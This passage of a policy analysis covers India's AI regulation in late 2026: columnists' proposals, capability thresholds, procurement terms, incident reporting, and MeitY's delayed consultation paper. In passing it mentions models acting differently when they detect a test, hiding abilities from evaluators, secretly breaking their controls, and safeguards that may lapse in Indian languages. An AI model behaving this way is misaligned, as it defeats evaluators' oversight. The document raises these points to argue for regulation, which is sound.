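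Samrat X and Sharma answered the distrust well. They thought the heads of the AI companies might be trying to fool the public and that AI might kill everybody anyway. A company can emphasise a danger to win favourable rules even when the danger is as large as it claims. Business Standard was similarly sceptical in its editorial, which called the executives' appeals "little more than performative virtue signalling" but still considered a voluntary slowdown desirable.

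By September, the Indian government had made binding rules about deepfakes and personal data but none about loss of control, so if either kind of harm was being neglected, it was loss of control. Some measures, such as a duty to report when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, would help with both.

Competition for skilled people is a more serious worry, because a small safety institute might have to choose between testing whether hiring software treats Dalit applicants fairly and testing whether a frontier model hides its abilities from evaluators. The hiring test would help people this year, although the frontier model test might matter more. Other countries' institutes can do some of the frontier model testing for India, but none of them is likely to test Indian hiring software.

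### Rules and poorer countries

Delay does the most harm in the poorest places. A rule that holds back a cancer-screening tool for a year is a nuisance in a city full of specialists, but could lead to deaths in a district with none. Even MK, who wanted a pause in frontier development, feared that American and Chinese companies could use one to preserve their lead.

The strength of this objection depends on what the rules restrict. Requiring a licence for every AI application would put much of the burden on Indian start-ups. If governments restricted only the training of more capable frontier models, the burden would fall on a few foreign companies, and Indians could keep using the models they already had.

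Indian companies may not need better models for some time. The head of NASSCOM said they had five to ten years of implementation work ahead even if innovation stopped immediately, according to Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026), published six days after Krishnan's statement. Although an industry leader has reason to tell clients that plenty of work remains, the estimate fits the evidence that most firms had adopted AI only superficially. If it is even half right, India would lose very little from the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

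This makes Krishnan's claims easier to reconcile than the "but" in the headline suggests, since India could get most of the near-term gains from existing models and still support a slowdown in frontier AI development.

A slowdown might still delay price cuts, which benefit poor users most, because progress at the frontier tends to make last year's abilities cheaper. However, companies could use the time to make existing models cheaper to run. MK proposed pairing a pause with wider access, public computing power and local-language systems.

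### Columnists who wanted India to act

Several commentators thought India should do more than use AI well. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), published within minutes of the report on Krishnan, urged the government to use legislation to shape AI safety in India and set an example for other emerging economies.

Ajay Kumar, whose Business Standard column is subtitled "India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence", proposed a different basis for regulation. He pointed out that the EU's AI Act mostly classifies systems by how and where people use them. But if a customer service system became able to find and correct mistakes in a company's operations on its own, its original classification would mean little.

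He therefore wanted India to consider capability thresholds. As a model became more capable or autonomous, its developer would have to meet stricter testing and oversight requirements, much as laboratories need stronger precautions for more dangerous pathogens. Officials would monitor systems continuously and have delegated authority to act quickly, as aviation regulators do when they find a fault in an aircraft.

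This would fit existential risk much better than the 2025 Guidelines' focus on applications. But measurement is harder for a model than for a pathogen in a test tube, which a laboratory can identify, because a model may perform differently when it detects a test.

In Business Standard, Desai put international agreement first among his four priorities. He wanted India to promote a negotiated consensus that AI must remain subject to control. But he also called the effects on employment and income distribution "perhaps the most important" subject for Indian policy, so his position is not clearly on either side of the debate.

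MK made the most specific proposal, which was for India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary agreement to pace development, with third-party inspections and a fixed review date. Independent evaluators would have access to training systems and incident reports, and governments would agree on which capabilities would trigger more tests or a temporary halt. MK criticised the Indian government for holding summits on AI without ever arguing publicly that some technical progress might need to slow.

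### India's levers over frontier developers

India could require developers to show their safety tests before they offer a frontier model to Indians. Ajay Kumar noted that developers around the world take account of European rules because the European market matters to them. India has more people than Europe but far fewer paying customers, so it has less power than its number of users suggests. If developers barely need Indian revenue, Indian demand does little to fund frontier development and so adds little danger, but India also has little influence over the developers.

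A demanding Indian test might therefore lead a company to launch elsewhere first. Handing over documents already prepared for European or American officials would take almost no extra work, and a company would be foolish to leave India over such a request. The government could also attach conditions to its data centre concessions, which matter to companies that pay tax and buy electricity in India even if they have few customers there.

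A ministry that buys AI for hospitals or schools can write safety terms into the contract without a new law. It could require outside test results, prompt notice of serious incidents, and the right to move its data to another supplier. These terms would make public services more resilient, but they would do less to change how a company trains its next model unless many ministries and state governments adopted them and spent enough to matter to the company.

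The AI Safety Institute needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Kulkarni cited Britain's AI Security Institute as an example of independent evaluation before deployment, and wanted India to be able to judge for itself whether a model was safe enough for Indian conditions.

India's most useful contribution might be testing safeguards in Indian languages. Desai's example of a model whose politics changed between English and Chinese suggests that safeguards could also vary between languages, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in Tamil or Bengali. Few foreign laboratories are as well placed to test this. The institute could run the tests on some of the subsidised computing capacity that is now idle, at least for models that can be downloaded.

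Reuters reported the RubyGems attack on 11 September, months after it happened. Indian companies that rely on the library would have wanted to know sooner. The government could require developers who sell in India to report serious losses of control wherever they occur, in confidence if necessary. It would have trouble checking compliance abroad, but a company caught hiding an incident would risk its Indian business. The reports would also give officials the evidence that the Guidelines called for before making stricter rules. Of the possible legal duties, this is probably the cheapest for companies to meet.

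**Diplomacy.** In the worked example, India can avoid the worst outcomes only by changing what other countries do, and diplomacy is the only direct way to do that. India might be able to mediate between Washington and Beijing. It might also be a credible advocate of restraint at the frontier, because its adoption-first policy makes it hard to accuse of hostility to the technology. It could start by asking that any agreement between the frontier states let other countries supply some of the evaluators and receive copies of the incident reports.

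So far, India's AI diplomacy has mostly been about access. MK found no restraint on frontier development in the declaration from the BRICS summit in New Delhi, where Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source models. Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, questioned whether countries would use the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for sharing successful applications that was one of the main results of India's summit in February. A pacing agreement would be much harder to reach than a shared library of applications, because the United States and China would each have to believe that the other was keeping to it.

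## The consultation paper promised and delayed, October to December 2026

On 8 October, three weeks after Business Today described the government's position on AI regulation as evolving, Vaishnaw said it was time for India to have a regulatory framework for AI and that a consultation paper would appear within a month. By 6 December the paper had not appeared, and MeitY blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models.

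### The announcement of 8 October

At the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI, Vaishnaw said, "I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper" (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). The paper's most important subject would be safety "related to AI use". It would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders, skills and ensuring that no section of society is left behind.

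The reported subjects did not include existential risk or loss of control. "Safety" could include both, but Vaishnaw spoke about safety in the use of AI, and a developer could lose control of a model in its own laboratory before any customer had used it. The paper could therefore cover everything on his list thoroughly and still leave out the danger that Krishnan had reportedly called real. Deccan Chronicle's *Vaishnaw Warns Of Global Turbulence From AI Disruptions, Financial Risks* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw warned of global turbulence from AI six days later, but he was talking about lost jobs, alongside the high debts of rich countries.

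A month was a short deadline for a subject that involves so many departments. "I'll request" suggests that officials had not finished the paper and perhaps had not started it, although the ministry had been discussing a law since the summer. In 2025, Ravindran's committee took about four months to turn a published draft and the public's comments into the final Guidelines. A consultation paper is easier to write than final guidelines because the ministry can include questions it has not yet answered.

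Vaishnaw's plans for adoption were more concrete. He estimated that the government needed another 10,000 graphics processing units, and the first tender would be for 5,000. According to *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026), the government will guarantee that it uses the chips for up to five years. This makes buying them less risky for a private operator.

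The government also planned to approve a panel of companies that could bid to supply AI to its departments. If companies had to accept safety terms to join the panel, every department that bought from it would benefit without negotiating its own terms. The reported plan does not include such terms.

### What "techno-legal" means

Vaishnaw said that law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal solution". He had raised the idea before, including at Davos in January, according to Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*. Under this approach, the law sets a duty, such as removing unlawful deepfakes, and technology helps companies carry it out and helps officials check that they have.

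Deepfake detection is the clearest example. In an earlier speech reported in Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*, Vaishnaw said researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur were developing detection algorithms that had reached very high accuracy. The three-hour takedown deadline starts only when an authority flags a fake, so someone must first find the video and complain, and copies may spread in the meantime. A good detector could find the fake as a user uploads it and then find the copies.

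But even very accurate software would need legal safeguards. Suppose that users upload a million videos a day, that 1,000 of them are deepfakes, and that the detector is right 99% of the time about both real and fake videos. It would catch 990 of the fakes, but it would also flag 9,990 real videos. If the law made platforms delete everything the software flagged, they would remove about ten real videos for every fake. The law would have to require a person to check the results, or at least give users a quick way to appeal.

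The same approach is much harder to apply to loss of control. Parliament could require developers to prove that they can stop a model, but that would take a technical test that a capable model could not fool, and nobody has a reliable one. If officials regulate the harms for which tools already exist, deepfakes will get most of the attention.

Vaishnaw described the AI Safety Institute as a virtual network of institutions, each working on a specific problem. This is a cheap way to use expertise that India already has, but such a network will study loss of control only if one of its members chooses to or the government pays for it.

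He also wanted the technology industry to take "primary responsibility" for the risks. This is a reasonable division of labour, since developers know their systems best. But it protects less well against a catastrophe because, as Sitharaman had said in September, the developer would bear only a small part of the loss. Someone else would need the power to make sure the developer had done its part.

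### From regulations to a law

On 23 October, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" and now required legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). This was firmer than his announcement two weeks earlier, when he mentioned "regulations". Those could have meant new rules under the Information Technology Act, which MeitY can write without a bill.

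The date, however, had become less firm. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that the paper would now come in the "coming weeks", although the original month still had two weeks left.

Vaishnaw did not explain why the risks had crossed the threshold, so the law's purpose is unclear. If he meant that models had become too capable, the obvious response would be to impose duties on the developers of the most capable ones. If he meant that deepfakes and fraud had become too common, the law might resemble the existing rules for platforms, with heavier penalties. He named banking, manufacturing and insurance among the industries adopting AI quickly, but set out no obligations for them.

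The minister said that human oversight should extend across AI systems and the ways people use them, which is the closest he came to discussing loss of control in his reported remarks that autumn. *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), in the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy, made the connection more directly by introducing the planned law with worldwide concern about models that secretly break the controls placed on them. That was the newspaper's framing, and the minister may have had other dangers in mind.

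The governance groups that Krishnan reportedly mentioned in September did not appear in these accounts. Vaishnaw already chaired the inter-ministerial group that MeitY had set up in April, and its tasks included studying gaps in the law. Yet on 8 October he said he would ask his department for the paper. The group may have contributed privately, but there is no public sign that it did.

### The delay

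The consultation paper was about four weeks late when Hindustan Times made the delay public in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). According to the headline and summary, the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid "global concerns over AI and encryption". Neither gives a new date or names an official.

The concern about encryption was days old. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies had found weaknesses and told the US government. On 5 December, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had restricted access to the findings and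 were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not think the weaknesses posed an immediate threat to the public.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems. If an AI found one, an attacker might be able to read private messages or forge a bank's digital signature, even if the bank had installed every security update. India would then have to replace the encryption in its payment systems and government databases, which could take years.

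This would be a decent reason to revise a paper that was supposed to cover cybersecurity. An official who finished a draft in early November would probably have written about criminals using AI to exploit faulty software, and might then have wanted to add a section on encryption. It is unclear whether this happened, since "developments in advanced AI models" could refer to almost anything from that autumn.

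It is much less convincing as a general reason for delay. AI models will keep advancing, so if the ministry waits for them to stabilise, it may never publish. A consultation paper is also one of the safest documents to publish while a technology is changing, because it isn't binding and readers can point out omissions. MeitY could have released the parts on deepfakes and harm to users in November and added a second paper on frontier models later. In October, six weeks before his ministry cited AI's progress to justify the delay, Vaishnaw had treated the growing risks as a reason to legislate.

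Ordinary slowness may explain part of the delay. A government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. It had not prepared the second by early October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

The delay could still be worth a few extra months if officials spend it working out what a developer should have to show before releasing a frontier model in India. If the paper eventually appears with October's list of subjects and nothing about frontier models, the ministry's explanation for the delay will look like an excuse.

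Britain also had no AI bill that autumn, but its government had at least explained the order in which it wanted to act. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on human control. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That order suits the risk of losing control of AI fairly well, because one country's law cannot do much about models that companies train elsewhere, but it does little for someone in Britain whom a chatbot harms next year. India promised domestic rules first and then missed its own deadline. The two positions are not far apart, since Vaishnaw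 had also urged the leading AI countries in October to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. India, a G20 member, could support the British proposal while it finishes its own paper.

### Krishnan on robotics

Two days before the news of the delay, IANS reported Krishnan's speech to TiEcon, a conference for entrepreneurs in the Delhi region. He said India had a "distinct advantage" in physical AI, which mainly means robots, and should turn its data into practical products. IANS did not report him mentioning existential risk or regulation, though a start-up conference is not an obvious place to raise either.

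A report released at the conference showed how hard this would be. Of the advanced technology companies surveyed, 95% had tested their products in the field or sold them, but 87% had no funding or were at the earliest stages of raising it. The companies complained about a shortage of investors willing to wait for returns, high research costs, and delays in testing and certification.

The complaint about certification shows why someone promoting AI might want the consultation paper as much as a regulator does. A farm robot that misjudges where a person is can injure them. Its manufacturer needs to know which tests it must pass and who pays if the robot fails, and investors will want to know too. Clear rules could help some of the companies Krishnan wants to promote, even if they cost those companies something.

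### How far the process had gone

A consultation paper is an early step towards a law. The ministry then has to read the comments, choose among the options and write a bill, and it may publish the draft for more comments. Even after Parliament passes the bill, companies may not have to comply until the government sets start dates and issues detailed rules.

| Step | Who takes it | Position on 6 December 2026 |
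|---|---|---|
| Announce a consultation | Minister | Done on 8 October |
| Publish the paper | MeitY | About four weeks late |
| Comment on it | Companies, experts and the public | Not started |
| Draft a bill | MeitY and the Ministry of Law | No public draft |
| Approve the bill | Cabinet | Not started |
| Pass it and give assent | Parliament and the President | Not started |
| Set start dates and issue detailed rules | Government, led by MeitY | Not started |

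The consultation on the Guidelines gives a rough idea of how long this one could take. MeitY published the draft governance report in January 2025 and extended the comment deadline from 27 January to 27 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *India*. The final version came out in November, ten months after the draft. At the same speed, if the new paper appeared in January 2027, MeitY would settle its position around November 2027, and the bill would still have to go through the Cabinet and Parliament. The six to twelve months in which Amodei thought AI might become able to take over the internet would have ended in September 2027.

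A law can take years to come fully into force after it is passed. Parliament passed the data protection law in 2023, but its final provisions will not take effect until 2027. Digital India was still listing a workshop in Hyderabad on 20 November 2026 to help organisations prepare.

The government could act faster on some of Vaishnaw's subjects by amending the intermediary rules again, as it did for deepfakes in February. Such an amendment would still not give the government the power to inspect a frontier model before its release.
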